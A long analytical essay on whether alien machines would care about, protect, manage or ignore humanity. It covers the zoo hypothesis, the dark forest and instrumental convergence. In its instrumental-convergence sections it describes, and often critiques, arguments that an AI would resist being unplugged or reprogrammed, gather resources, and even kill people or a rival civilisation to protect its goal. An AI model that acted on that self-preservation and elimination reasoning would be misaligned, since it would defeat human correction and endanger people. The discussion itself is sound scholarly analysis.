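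Long overstates what the search assumes. The search can succeed even if only a few civilisations transmit, for whatever reason. As he says himself, astronomers might also detect accidental signals from alien engines or industry. His better question, to which he has no answer, is how we would tell whether the senders of a deliberate signal were planning a conquest or were just curious.

### A belief can be projected and true

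A burglar might suspect his neighbour of burglary only because he is a burglar himself. That would be a bad reason, but the neighbour might still be a burglar. Concluding that a belief is false because it has a bad origin is the *genetic fallacy*.

Bayes' rule shows what projection does to the evidence. Let $H$ be the claim that alien machines have some particular motive, and let $B$ be the fact that people believe they do. Then

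$$\frac{P(H\mid B)}{P(\text{not }H\mid B)}=\frac{P(B\mid H)}{P(B\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}$$

If people would believe $H$ whether or not it was true, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the belief doesn't change the odds of $H$. Projection therefore makes the belief worthless as evidence for the motive but doesn't count as evidence against the motive.

Fear of nuclear war may well have drawn Drake's attention to how long civilisations last, but the last term of his equation belongs there anyway, because the number of detectable civilisations depends on it. If one civilisation becomes detectable every century and each stays detectable for 10,000 years, there will be about a hundred at any one time. If each stays detectable for only 200 years, there will be about two. Similarly, Charbonneau's history is a reason to check the arguments for a postbiological universe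 carefully, but we can't use it to decide whether they are wrong.

The idea of indifferent aliens may be a projection too. The comparison of humans to ants is based on how humans treat insects. Nobody has met a mind far above their own, so people can only imagine how one would treat us by drawing on how they treat creatures they consider beneath them. Someone who rejects the kindly alien guardian as a human fantasy should be equally suspicious of the indifferent one.

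The same objection doesn't work against every argument for indifference. For example, the argument that a slow probe must have left home before humans existed depends on distances and speeds, so how humans treat ants doesn't affect it.

Another argument for indifference doesn't require any psychology. A machine could have any of an enormous number of goals, such as sorting dust, cataloguing stars or finding prime numbers, and very few of them involve humans. If we know nothing about the machine, it might seem that we should expect it to be indifferent to us.

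This argument assumes that makers choose goals more or less at random, which they presumably don't. It also leaves out broad goals, such as protecting anything that can suffer, which cover humans without mentioning them.

Presuming no motive also cannot mean that every possibility is equally likely. If we give equal odds to concern, indifference and hostility, concern has a probability of one third. If we then split concern into protecting humans and managing them, and give equal odds to all four possibilities, the probability of concern rises to one half, though we have learned nothing new about aliens. Presuming no motive makes more sense as a refusal to rely heavily on any single guess.

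### Problems that every mind shares

The best reply to the cautious position is that some human-like traits may be universal. If humans have them because of problems that any intelligence would face, expecting them in aliens isn't projection.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in his 1985 essay *Communication with Alien Intelligence* that aliens would think enough like us for conversation to be possible. He reasoned that every problem solver has limited space, time and materials, so it can't try every possible action. It therefore needs ways to represent objects, causes and goals, to break hard problems into easier ones, and to remember which methods worked.

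Minsky also argued that simple processes tend to lead to the same ideas. He and his student Daniel Bobrow had once worked through the first few thousand of the simplest *Turing machines*, which are idealised computers that follow a short list of rules for reading and writing symbols. Most of these soon stopped, erased their data or went round in circles. The few that did anything interesting all performed the same form of counting. Minsky thought that evolving minds would likewise come across ideas such as arithmetic early, because nothing else as simple does the same job.

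Minsky's argument applies to designed machines as well as animals because it is about limits on problem solving, however the problem solver came to exist. Even a planet's worth of computing power is finite, and a machine can't be in two star systems at once. So it would be reasonable to expect an alien machine to plan, keep track of its goals and avoid wasting fuel.

But these traits of thinking don't determine a machine's goals. A machine needs to economise whether its goal is to protect humans or to sort dust. Scarcity could give it instrumental goals, such as securing energy, but these could give it at most a strategic interest in humans. Minsky claimed only that we could converse with aliens who were motivated to cooperate, so his argument assumes a motive towards us and can't show that one exists.

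In *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2020), the Cambridge zoologist Arik Kershenbaum argues that natural selection must operate on other planets too, because it is the only process we know of that can produce complex life without a designer. Animals on Earth have often evolved similar solutions to the same problem, as birds, bats and insects did when they separately evolved wings. Kershenbaum expects alien animals to face familiar problems, such as finding energy and avoiding predators, and expects many of them to have evolved movement, communication and social life in response.

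If he is right, some of the motives behind these behaviours may be common too. A social animal needs some reason to stay with its group, and an animal that searches for food may do better if it investigates unfamiliar things. Expecting something like sociability or curiosity in such creatures would not be projection.

Natural selection would have shaped an alien machine's makers, but the machine would inherit their motives only if they built those motives in. Humans evolved to like sweet food, for example, but have never built a calculator that wants sugar. The makers' motives would be more likely to influence what they built the machine to do. A species with no curiosity about other worlds and no wish to expand would have little reason to launch an interstellar probe, so the makers of any probe that reached us may well have been curious or expansionist. This is a modest reason to expect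 such a probe to have a human-like motive.

Selection could also act on the machines directly if they copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for materials. It would then favour the probes that left the most copies. A probe that spent its fuel studying whales would leave fewer descendants than one that moved on to the next asteroid, so over many generations selection might remove the curiosity that the makers had built in. A machine that never copied itself wouldn't evolve this way.

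Even motives that natural selection does produce needn't be about humans. Social animals evolved to care about their relatives and group members, and nothing in that process requires them to care about another species, let alone one from another planet. Wolves, for example, are intensely social but still hunt elk. Some humans do care about other animals, but whether intelligent beings in general would is a question about values that natural selection doesn't settle. Curiosity is a more promising reason for interest in humans because it can extend to anything new, though it would apply to beetles as well.

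## The case that they would watch over or manage humanity

The case that alien machines would look after us starts from the observation that aliens seem never to have disturbed Earth. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his lunch companions at Los Alamos where everybody was. The *Fermi paradox*, named after him, is that a galaxy as old and large as ours should have produced civilisations with plenty of time to reach us, yet nobody has seen one. One solution is that they know about us and have decided to leave us alone.

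### Ball's zoo

The astronomer John Ball named this idea the zoo hypothesis in 1973. Centauri Dreams' *Life Elsewhere?* (2024) points out that Olaf Stapledon's 1937 novel *Star Maker* had already featured aliens who watch without interfering.

Ball argued against the popular belief that aliens are trying to talk to us. According to Universe Today's *Beyond "Fermi's Paradox" VIII*, he assumed that life appears wherever conditions are right, and that many places have such conditions. Like Rees, he expected very few civilisations to be at our stage now, with most either far behind us or a few million years ahead. He thought the advanced ones would eventually destroy, tame or absorb those that fell behind, so only the most advanced ones matter. *The Laboratory Hypothesis* (Felton, 2022) quotes Ball's description of them as "in some sense, in control of the universe".

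Beings with that much power could easily talk to us if they wished. Ball thought the only explanation for their silence was that they were avoiding us on purpose and had set aside our part of space as a zoo.

Humans do something similar with nature reserves and with some isolated peoples whom governments have decided not to contact. In Ball's perfect zoo, the animals never meet their keepers and don't know they have any. Humans in such a zoo would have the same evidence as humans in an empty galaxy, so we can't tell from silence alone which we live in.

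Ball (1985), in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, sorted the explanations into ten categories, from no other civilisations at all to an all-powerful god. Two are versions of the zoo hypothesis, one in which a few alien scientists discreetly study us and another in which the study is more thorough. He thought advanced aliens must know about us, because humans will surely catalogue the galaxy's planets with life as soon as they can, and he saw no reason why aliens would do less. He also expected humanity to be able to take over the galaxy with unmanned probes within a few hundred thousand years. If so, an older civilisation's probes have had ample time to get here, and any zookeepers here would probably be machines.

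Ball admitted that aliens might know about us and not care, which he called a likely but very unpopular answer. He also reasoned that if aliens could easily destroy us but haven't, then either we are worth more to them alive or we don't get in their way much. An indifferent machine would fit the second description, so this argument doesn't help to choose between indifference and the zoo hypothesis.

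The 1973 paper also contains a variant that Ball found "morbid and grotesque", the *laboratory hypothesis*, in which humanity is part of an experiment. Unlike Ball's zookeeper, who leaves the animals alone, an experimenter may change their food or turn up the heat to see what happens, and needn't wish them well. Ball put this idea outside science because it leads nowhere, makes no predictions and undermines its own premises. He explained in 1985 that if aliens are meddling in our affairs, our observations are suspect, including those the hypothesis started from.

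### Why anyone would keep a zoo

Ball describes how a zoo would look from the inside but gives little reason why its keepers would want one. Writers have since suggested that the keepers might be protecting a developing culture, quarantining it until it meets some standard, or controlling a possible danger.

The argument for protection is that contact would end the independence of human culture. Ball quotes a 1977 paper by Kuiper and Morris, who thought that our own development would stop if a superior civilisation gave us all its knowledge. Ball sympathised, since he would rather do research than be a pupil for ever. In *Inflation-Theory Implications for Extraterrestrial Visitation*, Deardorff, Haisch and colleagues (2005) give the aliens a stake too, since advanced civilisations may value what they can learn from an uncontaminated species more than talking to it. Contact would make that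 learning harder, because once humans had read an alien encyclopedia, it would be hard to say which of their later ideas were their own.

Such patience might be easy for the keepers. Nielsen (2015) points out in *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment* that human civilisation's 10,000 years are only one per cent of the life of a million-year-old civilisation. But keepers who want only information would have no reason to go on protecting us once they had learned all they could.

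Tough, in *What Role Will Extraterrestrials Play In Humanity's Future?*, went much further in 1986. He thought unobtrusive observers probably wanted to help us a good deal by preventing a nuclear holocaust, reducing other grave dangers over the long term, and improving ordinary life. He put the chance of contact or interaction within thirty years at perhaps one in four. Those thirty years ended in 2016 without confirmed contact, which is only weak evidence against his estimate.

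Secret help is hard to rule out. It could explain why there has been no nuclear war since 1945, but so could luck and deterrence. The disasters that guardians evidently did not prevent are more informative. Smallpox killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century before humans eradicated it. A guardian that cared about each human life would have had strong reason to intervene, but one that cared only about the survival of the species, or about letting its culture develop unaided, might not have. So if there is a guardian, it is more likely to be protecting humanity as a whole than individual humans.

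The novelist James Cambias thinks a policy of this kind is arrogant because the keepers ignore what the species wants and give it no choice, according to Centauri Dreams' *Galactic ‘Nature Preserves’ over Deep Time* (2024). He may be right, but his objection doesn't make a zoo less likely, since aliens could be arrogant and still keep one.

Aliens might be keeping humanity in a temporary quarantine. Martyn Fogg's *interdict hypothesis*, proposed in 1987, is described in *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) as the idea that advanced civilisations share a policy of avoiding all contact with newcomers to their "Galactic Club" and showing no visible sign of themselves. David Brin had already suggested in 1983 that observers might be waiting for us to become mature enough to join. The entrance requirements are unknown, but they might be technical, such as developing the faster-than-light engine that ends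 the isolation in *Star Trek*, or moral, such as giving up war.

James Deardorff's *embargo*, from the same decade, is less complete. The aliens withhold open contact but let some signs of themselves through, which would account for some UFO reports. *Fermi's Paradox* calls this use of UFOs "clearly problematic". Deardorff and colleagues defend it with a study of 3,201 reports that the US Air Force collected between 1947 and 1952. Investigators failed to explain 38 per cent of the military sightings they rated excellent, but only about 20 per cent of those they rated poor. Deardorff and colleagues would expect the opposite pattern if every sighting were a mistake. That doesn't follow, because an ordinary explanation also has more to account for when a report is detailed. Even an unexplained sighting wouldn't show that aliens had imposed an embargo, or why.

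Loeb said in IBTimes UK's *Aliens Would Be 'Pretty Disappointed' By Human Lust For War* that aliens might be laughing at us, or watching to make sure that we don't become dangerous to them. He said this in April 2026 while complaining about how much humans spend on fighting one another, citing the war in Ukraine as an example. Four months later, he said that visitors wouldn't care about territory or presidents. The two remarks can be reconciled, because a machine that doesn't care who wins a war could still have a strategic interest in what humans would do with better weapons.

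The aerospace engineer Kelvin Long calculates that a one-tonne probe travelling at 5 per cent of the speed of light carries as much energy as about 27 megatons of TNT, more than a thousand times the yield of the first atomic test. Aliens in its path couldn't be sure it was a scientific mission until it slowed down. Long thinks humans may be within decades of a turning point in space technology, so he expects any nearby aliens to be monitoring us already. After that, he thinks they will either greet us or confine us to the solar system.

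The economist Robin Hanson has a more elaborate account, meant to make sense of UFOs if some of them were alien craft. *UFOs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that the aliens could be our "panspermia siblings", meaning that life from a common source reached both their star system and ours. Their world government bans interstellar colonies, because independent colonies would threaten its rulers' status and let people escape its most treasured regulations. Humans who spread through the galaxy would break the same rule, so the aliens come here to get us to obey it voluntarily. People tend to copy those they look up to, and the aliens hope that we will place them at the top of our own status ladder and imitate them. They show us only brief, impressive glimpses of simple shapes that accelerate wildly and make no sound, so that we can't work out their technology or find their bases.

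Hanson claims only that this story isn't crazy. *Point by point reply to Yudkowsky on UFOs* quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that aliens who wanted to shape our opinions could rewrite our brains, and that those who wanted status could find better ways to get it than disreputable UFO stories. The first point is weak if the aliens want voluntary obedience. The second is harder to answer, because most scientists don't admire UFOs, and nearly eighty years of sightings haven't noticeably discouraged humans from space travel.

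Hanson's visitors might not be alien machines. He suggests that such a government might also ban advanced artificial intelligence and require its citizens to keep their biological bodies. Either way, the visitors could keep us at home without caring what else happened to us.

### The zoo or nothing

In a 2024 paper in *Nature Astronomy*, the planetary scientist Ian Crawford and the astrobiologist Dirk Schulze-Makuch argued that the other explanations for the absence of aliens are so poor that only two remain. Either technological civilisations are extremely rare, perhaps non-existent, or they are hiding from us. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, restates the argument, which has roughly these steps:

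1. If life and technology arise easily, most technological species are much older than ours. The galaxy's rocky planets are about 7 billion years old on average and Earth is 4.5 billion, so the average head start is about 2.5 billion years.
2. With that much time, at least some of them would have come here or done something we would notice, unless they were hiding.
3. Nobody has ever taken over Earth, since its own life has evolved here for billions of years without obvious interference.
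4. Such species have therefore either never been common or have chosen to hide.

Crawford shows why the absence of alien settlement on Earth is harder to explain than the absence of alien radio signals. Suppose one technological species arises in the galaxy each year and lasts a thousand years. About a thousand would exist now, and the nearest would probably be several thousand light-years away, so it would not be surprising if radio telescopes had missed it. But about ten billion would have existed over the galaxy's history, enough for one star in ten to have hosted one. It would be strange if none of them had ever settled here.

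The second step is the most doubtful. Aliens who could reach us might not bother, as in Ball's unpopular category, and they wouldn't need to hide if they never did anything we could see. *After all of this time searching for aliens* (2024) reports Crawford's view that technological life is likely to transform its surroundings so much that we should see it. His figure of ten billion species supports his argument, because only one of them would need to be expansionist. Assuming that every species lacks interest in Earth is almost as demanding as assuming that they all agree to protect it.

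Crawford and Schulze-Makuch disagree about which of the two remaining answers is right. Crawford thinks it more likely that nobody is there. Schulze-Makuch favours the zoo hypothesis, partly because of the number of UAP reports and partly because of the *Copernican principle*, the assumption that humans don't occupy a special place in the universe. He can't believe that we are so rare. *Oumuamua Is Not a Probe Sent to our Solar System* (2021) uses the same principle against the zoo hypothesis, which supposedly makes humans special because the aliens are hiding from us.

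Both appeals are weak. If every planet with life is a reserve, Earth isn't special. And our existence isn't evidence that intelligence is common, because any species that wonders about this must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, however few such planets there are.

### One dissenter

The zoo has a serious problem of its own if many civilisations exist, because every one of them has to respect it. This is the *uniformity of motive* objection. If each of $n$ civilisations independently has a probability $p$ of breaking the rule, the probability that nobody breaks it is

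$$(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 1 per cent, ten civilisations would all keep the rule about nine times in ten, but a thousand would all keep it only about once in 23,000. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch add that the rule may have had to last for billions of years. In a passage that Centauri Dreams' *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?* (2024) quotes, they credit Stapledon with seeing the difficulty in 1937, when he wrote that different races were likely to have different policies for the galaxy. An agreement among Earth's present neighbours also wouldn't be enough, because stars orbit the galaxy's centre at different rates and so the neighbours keep changing.

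We would not notice every breach. If a dissident crew had landed in the Jurassic, looked around and left, we would probably never know. The objection is strongest for breaches by settlers, who would have changed the planet, or by anyone who wanted to contact us in the past century.

Defenders of the zoo hypothesis can also reject the assumption that civilisations decide independently. Civilisations might all come to the same view, perhaps through moral progress, or one might decide for the rest. The radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell suggested that the first advanced civilisation could have claimed the galaxy and imposed its rules on every later one. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) reaches a similar result from how self-copying probes would spread. In some of its scenarios, Earth lies within a single civilisation's zone of control, so no other civilisation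 needs to agree.

Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, doubts that one power could control the whole galaxy, because civilisations arise far apart and at different times. For the zoo hypothesis to be a strong explanation, each dominant civilisation must hand the rule on to the next without a break. If several powers each control part of the galaxy instead, the hypothesis fails if even one of them favours interference, just as it would if a single civilisation dissented.

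Long-lived machines would make enforcement much easier. A guard post whose goals included the rule wouldn't have to wait for orders, which could take 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. In *The Zoo Hypothesis*, Cambias (2024) supposes that the keepers have a ring of guard posts, "possibly automated", around the protected region. Machines that don't die would also avoid the succession problem Forgan raises, since the power that made the rule could still be enforcing it a billion years later.

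The uniformity would then depend on engineering rather than politics. Millions of guard posts would have to repair and copy themselves for longer than animals have existed on Earth, without the rule changing in any of them. They could check one another's code and destroy any post whose code had changed. That may be more reliable than a treaty, but nobody has built anything that lasted even a thousandth as long as the posts would need to. Enforcement also explains only how a rule could last, not why the first power to spread through the galaxy would choose to protect living planets rather than mine them.

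Amri Wandel, an astrophysicist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, instead proposes a shorter period of hiding. If aliens are interested mainly in technological societies, they need to have hidden for only a few thousand years, perhaps a few hundred. A universal agreement to hide is far more plausible over that period, but the zoo hypothesis then explains much less. If nobody was protecting Earth before humans had technology, it doesn't explain why nobody settled the planet.

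### Keepers who don't want to be found

The other main objection is that the hypothesis of a perfectly hidden guardian predicts nothing beyond what we already see. Ball partly conceded this, writing that his hypothesis could be falsified but not confirmed, even in principle, because the keepers can make sure we never find them. Taken literally, this has the odd consequence that finding a keeper would refute Ball's prediction while also showing that we live in a zoo.

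*On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (2011) divides zoo hypotheses into testable and untestable ones. If aliens avoid contact but don't hide their equipment, we can look for probes in the solar system. If they deliberately hide, the idea is untestable, and the paper calls it "a distraction". Untestability is a good reason not to organise research around perfect concealment, but it isn't evidence that concealment is false, a distinction Ball also drew.

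Perfect concealment may be impossible even for very advanced keepers. Cambias argues that you can't hide a star system whose inhabitants operate on a large scale between the stars. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch point to the waste heat that any large user of energy gives off, and to the many inhabited planets that a crowded galaxy would contain.

Long considers a shell around the solar system that would filter out artificial signals. With a radius of 100 times the distance from Earth to the Sun, a thickness of 100 metres and a density of 20 kilograms per cubic metre, it would weigh about three times as much as the Sun and disturb the planets' orbits. That weight depends on the thickness he chose, since a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick would weigh less than the Moon. His better evidence is that the two Voyager spacecraft have travelled well beyond that distance and still send back data,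 so any barrier must be further out.

Crawford has proposed a test that doesn't depend on the keepers making a mistake. Any spacefaring species produces debris, and starlight would eventually push the smallest pieces, such as micron-sized specks of unusual alloys, into interstellar space. Some would drift into the solar system and settle in lunar soil. Keepers who could hide their cities might be unable to stop this dust. Large numbers of such specks would show that spacefaring species had been common, which would rule out the "nothing" in "the zoo or nothing". They wouldn't prove that a zoo exists, because the species that made them might all be extinct.

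Finding many planets with rich life but no technology through telescopes could be another hint. However, Crawford notes that intelligence or technology might be very unlikely to evolve. Schulze-Makuch, who is more optimistic, expects human instruments to improve until we can see the keepers' home planets, and expects the keepers to have accidents. He thinks there might be proof within 15 years, and has bet Crawford a bottle of whiskey on it.

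The easiest way to test whether aliens are watching us is to ask them. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015), by João Pedro de Magalhães, suggests broadcasting an invitation to anyone who is already watching. An earlier project had put a similar invitation on a website, where aliens could reply by email. A reply would settle the matter, but we would learn little from silence, because aliens who had decided not to talk to us would presumably ignore the invitation.

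None of these tests would reveal why the keepers were hiding, but each proposed motive implies a different condition for them to stop. Tough's helpers should act if humanity is about to destroy itself. A quarantine should end when we meet the standard, whatever it is. Keepers who fear us should act when we can send fast probes to other stars, and Long suggests fitting spacecraft with instruments that could detect interference. If we are confined, he says, our interstellar missions may keep failing until we decide that such travel is impossible. But spacecraft also fail without interference. Engineers traced a serious computer fault on Voyager 1 to a bad chip, which cosmic rays had probably damaged. One lost probe would therefore not show that we are confined, though a long series of well-built probes that all failed at the same distance from the Sun would be hard to explain by chance.

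## The case that they would watch us without caring about us

A machine could confine humans to the solar system purely to protect something they might one day damage. The reason to expect such strategic interest comes from research on artificial intelligence. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share certain instrumental goals. If it is true, we can predict some of what an alien machine would do without knowing its final goals.

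### A robot that only wants to play chess

The AI researcher Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His usual example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) explains that the robot has a reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it, because it can't win games while unplugged. If one engineer keeps trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill him, and nothing in its goal counts against murder.

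The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its best-known form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that some things would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is one, because an agent that still exists next year can still work towards its goal then. Another is keeping its final goals unchanged. A machine that wants to map comets will map fewer of them if it lets someone reprogram it to map volcanoes. Bostrom thinks keeping its goals matters even more than survival to software that can copy itself, since it may not mind which copy carries on as long as one with the same goal does.

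Resources are useful for almost any goal, even one that seems easy to satisfy. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using more resources to check that there were 32.

Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests an urge. Most people feel no urge to file a tax return, but they file one to avoid trouble that would interfere with things they do want. An alien machine could protect itself for the same kind of reason, so we can expect it to do so without assuming it feels fear.

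### Pulsars and a possible rival

Suppose an alien machine wants only to catalogue pulsars, the spinning remains of dead stars that emit regular pulses of radiation. Humans don't affect pulsars, and the machine doesn't care about human welfare. But it has a reason to watch humans, because they build computers and might one day build a rival machine that attacks it or takes the asteroids it uses for spare parts.

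Bostrom describes a standard way to calculate what information is worth to an agent:

$$\text{value of information}=E[\text{best choice with it}]-E[\text{best choice without it}]$$

Here $E$ is the result the agent can expect on average, measured for this machine in pulsars catalogued. Say it will catalogue another 100,000 if nobody disturbs it, but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that humans will build a rival that destroys it before it catalogues any more. It could move somewhere safe, but would then catalogue 5,000 fewer.

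If the machine doesn't watch us, it should stay where it is, because it can then expect 99,000 pulsars, while moving would leave it with 95,000. If it watches closely enough to learn in time whether the rival is coming, it can stay in the 99 per cent of cases where we are harmless and move in the other 1 per cent, for an expected 99,950. Watching therefore raises its expected total by 950 pulsars, so it should watch us if doing so means giving up fewer than that.

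If the machine would lose only ten pulsars by killing everyone on Earth, killing us straight away would leave it with 99,990, which is better than staying put and hoping. Watching first would then be worth only 9.9 pulsars. So the easier we are to kill, the less reason such a machine has to watch us first.

Information is also useless if it couldn't change what the machine does. A machine that nobody could ever harm would have no defensive reason to watch us.

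### Spies with unknown goals

William Lane builds a full account of alien behaviour on instrumental convergence. He calls it the *dual-goals hypothesis*, and it covers alien civilisations of any kind, including one that consists of a single artificial intelligence. The argument in Lane (2025), in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, runs roughly as follows:

1. An advanced civilisation would have ultimate goals, but we can know nothing about them.
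2. Whatever they were, it would need to survive and acquire resources to achieve them.
3. It could make goods at home more cheaply than it could ship them between stars, so the resource it would want from other planets is information.
4. Other civilisations might threaten its survival, so it would want to find them before they became dangerous.
5. It would therefore send probes to promising planets, hide them there, and collect information until the danger from the inhabitants outweighed the value of what it was learning. Then it would remove the danger.

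Lane calls the last part "termination", meaning whatever the watcher thinks is enough to end the threat, which might not involve extinction. The programme would be slow but feasible. Self-copying probes spreading at a hundredth of the speed of light could travel from the galaxy's centre to its edge in about five million years, far less than the billions of years' head start that an early civilisation could have had.

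The probes would hide partly because spying works best in secret. In rock, paper, scissors, knowing your opponent's next move helps only if they don't know you know. Humans who found a probe might also interfere with it, copy its technology, or work out where it came from and tell the rest of the galaxy.

Lane expects the watchers to want information about weapons, but also about biology, inventions and art. He gives the example of George de Mestral, who invented Velcro after burdock seeds stuck to his socks. A civilization on a planet without hooked seeds might never think of Velcro, however advanced it was.

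The third step doesn't quite follow from the first two. Lane's *Self-Preservation and Information* gives a fuller version of the argument, which sets aside the machines' ultimate goals because they seem unlikely to affect us unless they expressly involve less advanced civilisations. But that overlooks broad goals, such as protecting anything that can suffer.

Lane's case for general curiosity is also weaker than his case for spying on weapons. He argues that any complex system needs curiosity to survive, so an advanced civilisation would want information even when it had no use for it. But Bostrom thinks an agent might not value knowledge for its own sake. The pulsar machine has a reason to learn about our missiles, but not to collect our folk songs. Lane could reply that nobody knows in advance which facts will prove useful, as burdock seeds did in the invention of Velcro. That is a good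 reason to collect information when doing so takes little effort, but it doesn't show that the machine would cross the galaxy for it.

He also accuses the traditional search for alien signals of projecting its founders' values onto aliens, but then supports his own account with Sun Tzu and Dick Cheney. He says he uses human behaviour only to check his conclusions, but Cheney is a poor check. Lane cites Cheney's remark that the United States had to treat a 1 per cent chance of al-Qaeda getting help with a nuclear weapon as a certainty. The pulsar machine would be wrong to reason that way, because it should move if it is certain that a rival is coming but stay where it is if the chance is only 1 per cent.

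### What they might learn from us

In *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens?*, Magnus Vinding argues that gathering information is the most plausible single motive for aliens to be here, though he doesn't claim that it is more likely than all the others combined. Under this *information-gain hypothesis*, they would come to study how life on Earth has evolved and what it will become.

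His argument depends on life being rare. If only a few civilisations have ever arisen within the aliens' reach, they would learn a lot from each one about how civilisations develop. This could matter to aliens who expect to spread until they meet others doing the same. They could simulate those future neighbours, but their simulations would be more accurate if they had studied some real examples, including species that nearly built a civilisation.

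Vinding puts the chance that such aliens would avoid being clearly visible at about 75 per cent, since interference could spoil the study. The remaining 25 per cent allows for open experiments. In a Twitter poll by Robin Hanson, more than 65 per cent of 1,243 people said the most likely main motive for a visit was to study us as an independent example of evolution. The poll shows that the idea comes naturally to people, which is weak evidence about aliens.

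Watchers of this kind might even protect us. Vinding suggests that they could occasionally intervene to stop humans from destroying themselves, because they would learn more about other expanding civilisations if humanity survived. A machine that prevented a nuclear war for this reason would be hard to tell apart from one that cared about us, at least until it had learned enough and no longer had this reason to protect us.

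If humans began to spread to other stars, Vinding's watchers might find that the most informative part of their study, while Lane's might take it as the signal to end theirs.

### Hunters and berserkers

A more hostile version of strategic interest comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*, which compares the universe to a forest full of silent, armed hunters. Each civilisation stays hidden and destroys any other it finds. In Lane's reconstruction of the reasoning, civilisations on different planets can't understand one another well enough to build trust. A harmless one can quickly become dangerous, as humans did when they developed modern technology in about three hundred years. And whoever strikes first may win outright, because the victim might never learn where the attack came from.

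The zoo hypothesis requires every civilisation to follow the same rule against contacting us, whereas the dark forest hypothesis requires only one that attacks any others it finds. The rest either hide or are destroyed, so we hear nothing from them.

Lane objects that a civilisation that cared only about survival would not wait for its neighbours to reveal themselves. It could send probes everywhere and destroy any society that might someday become dangerous. He calls this a "Berserker" strategy, a name that recalls the killing machines in Fred Saberhagen's science fiction. Humans have never hidden and are still here, so apparently no ancient civilisation within reach of Earth has followed this strategy. Vinding similarly argues that watchers whose overriding aim was to stop us from becoming a threat would presumably have acted against us long ago.

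Our survival is weaker evidence against hunters who wait to hear radio signals. A missile sent in reply to our earliest broadcasts would probably not have reached us yet, unless the hunters lived very close by. But waiting would expose such a hunter to the risk it feared. From 100 light-years away, it would hear us a century late, and its missile would take another thousand years to arrive. By then we would have had 1,100 years of the rapid progress that makes young civilisations frightening, so a hunter that acted consistently on that fear would have come early instead of waiting for a signal.

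Lane says we have survived because our value as a source of information still outweighs the danger we pose. But a very old machine has a lot to lose. Suppose it expects to exist for another billion years and, generously, that it values a year of studying us as much as a year of its own existence. Leaving us alone for one more year is then worthwhile only if the chance that the delay leads to its destruction is below one in a billion.

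Lane answers that a probe close to Earth could judge the risk accurately and act in time, and that we aren't yet a danger to anyone. But a watcher that accepted so little risk would have to act early. Lane thinks superintelligent AI may be the most threatening technology and may appear on Earth within a decade. If we built it and nothing happened to us, either no such watcher would be here or it would be very confident that it could still stop us.

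### Which step the critics dispute

Several philosophers have questioned instrumental convergence, though they were writing about AI on Earth. If they are right, Lane's second step is in trouble.

Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that it isn't always rational to pursue something that would be useful to have. A billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he probably won't try to become a billionaire, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Whether a superintelligent agent should pursue something likewise depends on the time and resources it would take, the risks, and what else the agent could do.

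He then tests the thesis with decision theory. He imagines an agent with desires picked at random from all possible desires, and asks whether it is more likely than chance to make certain choices. He finds that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to luck, preserve its desires and give it more choices later. He finds no such general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. For example, an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible would have no reason to take over the world first, because that would delay the delivery.

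Makers presumably don't choose goals at random, however, and survival is more useful for a goal that takes millions of years than for a short errand such as buying milk. There is also a selection effect, because a machine that took no care to survive is less likely to have lasted long enough to reach us. This supports Lane's second step without any claim about what all rational agents would do. But it is evidence only for the traits that kept the machine going, which might have been thick shielding and good repair routines rather than a habit of watching its neighbours.

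In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin accepts that an agent has an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes one of its goals, but he disputes Bostrom's premise that acquiring extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal. An umbrella promotes your goal of staying dry only if you have that goal and the umbrella isn't full of holes. Philosophers have explained what "promoting" a goal means in terms of probability or of fit, and Sharadin argues that neither account supports the premise. He says the same reasoning could apply to extreme power or influence. That would weaken the case for expecting a network of armed probes across the galaxy more than the case for expecting one machine that monitors its nearest neighbour.

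In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals, one of the few claims that Gallow's results support. They argue that a machine that gives up cataloguing pulsars for comets doesn't fail to take the means to its goal, because it no longer has that goal. One possible reply is that the machine still wants to catalogue pulsars when it decides whether to allow the change. Even if their argument is right, the machine could still have a reason to avoid being destroyed, but it would have less reason to worry about a rival that might reprogram it.

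Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that AIs might want power but doubt that they would want it strongly enough to destroy humanity. A country that seeks power doesn't necessarily wipe out its competitors, partly because it may care at least a little about their people. That is a reason to doubt that every powerful agent would destroy its rivals, but an indifferent machine wouldn't care about us even a little, so it would need some other reason to spare us.

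Bostrom himself says that instrumental reasons become much harder to predict when an agent might face others as powerful as itself. The dark forest is such a situation. A strike might remove a rival, but it might also reveal the attacker's location to a stronger one. Instrumental convergence implies that a machine has a reason to avoid being destroyed, but we can't infer from it whether the machine should attack, hide, negotiate or move away.

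### Could we ever be a threat?

A machine millions of years ahead of us might still worry about humans. Lane thinks we are no danger now, but that a very long-lived civilisation would look much further ahead than we do. A risk a million years away might seem to it the way a risk a hundred years away seems to us.

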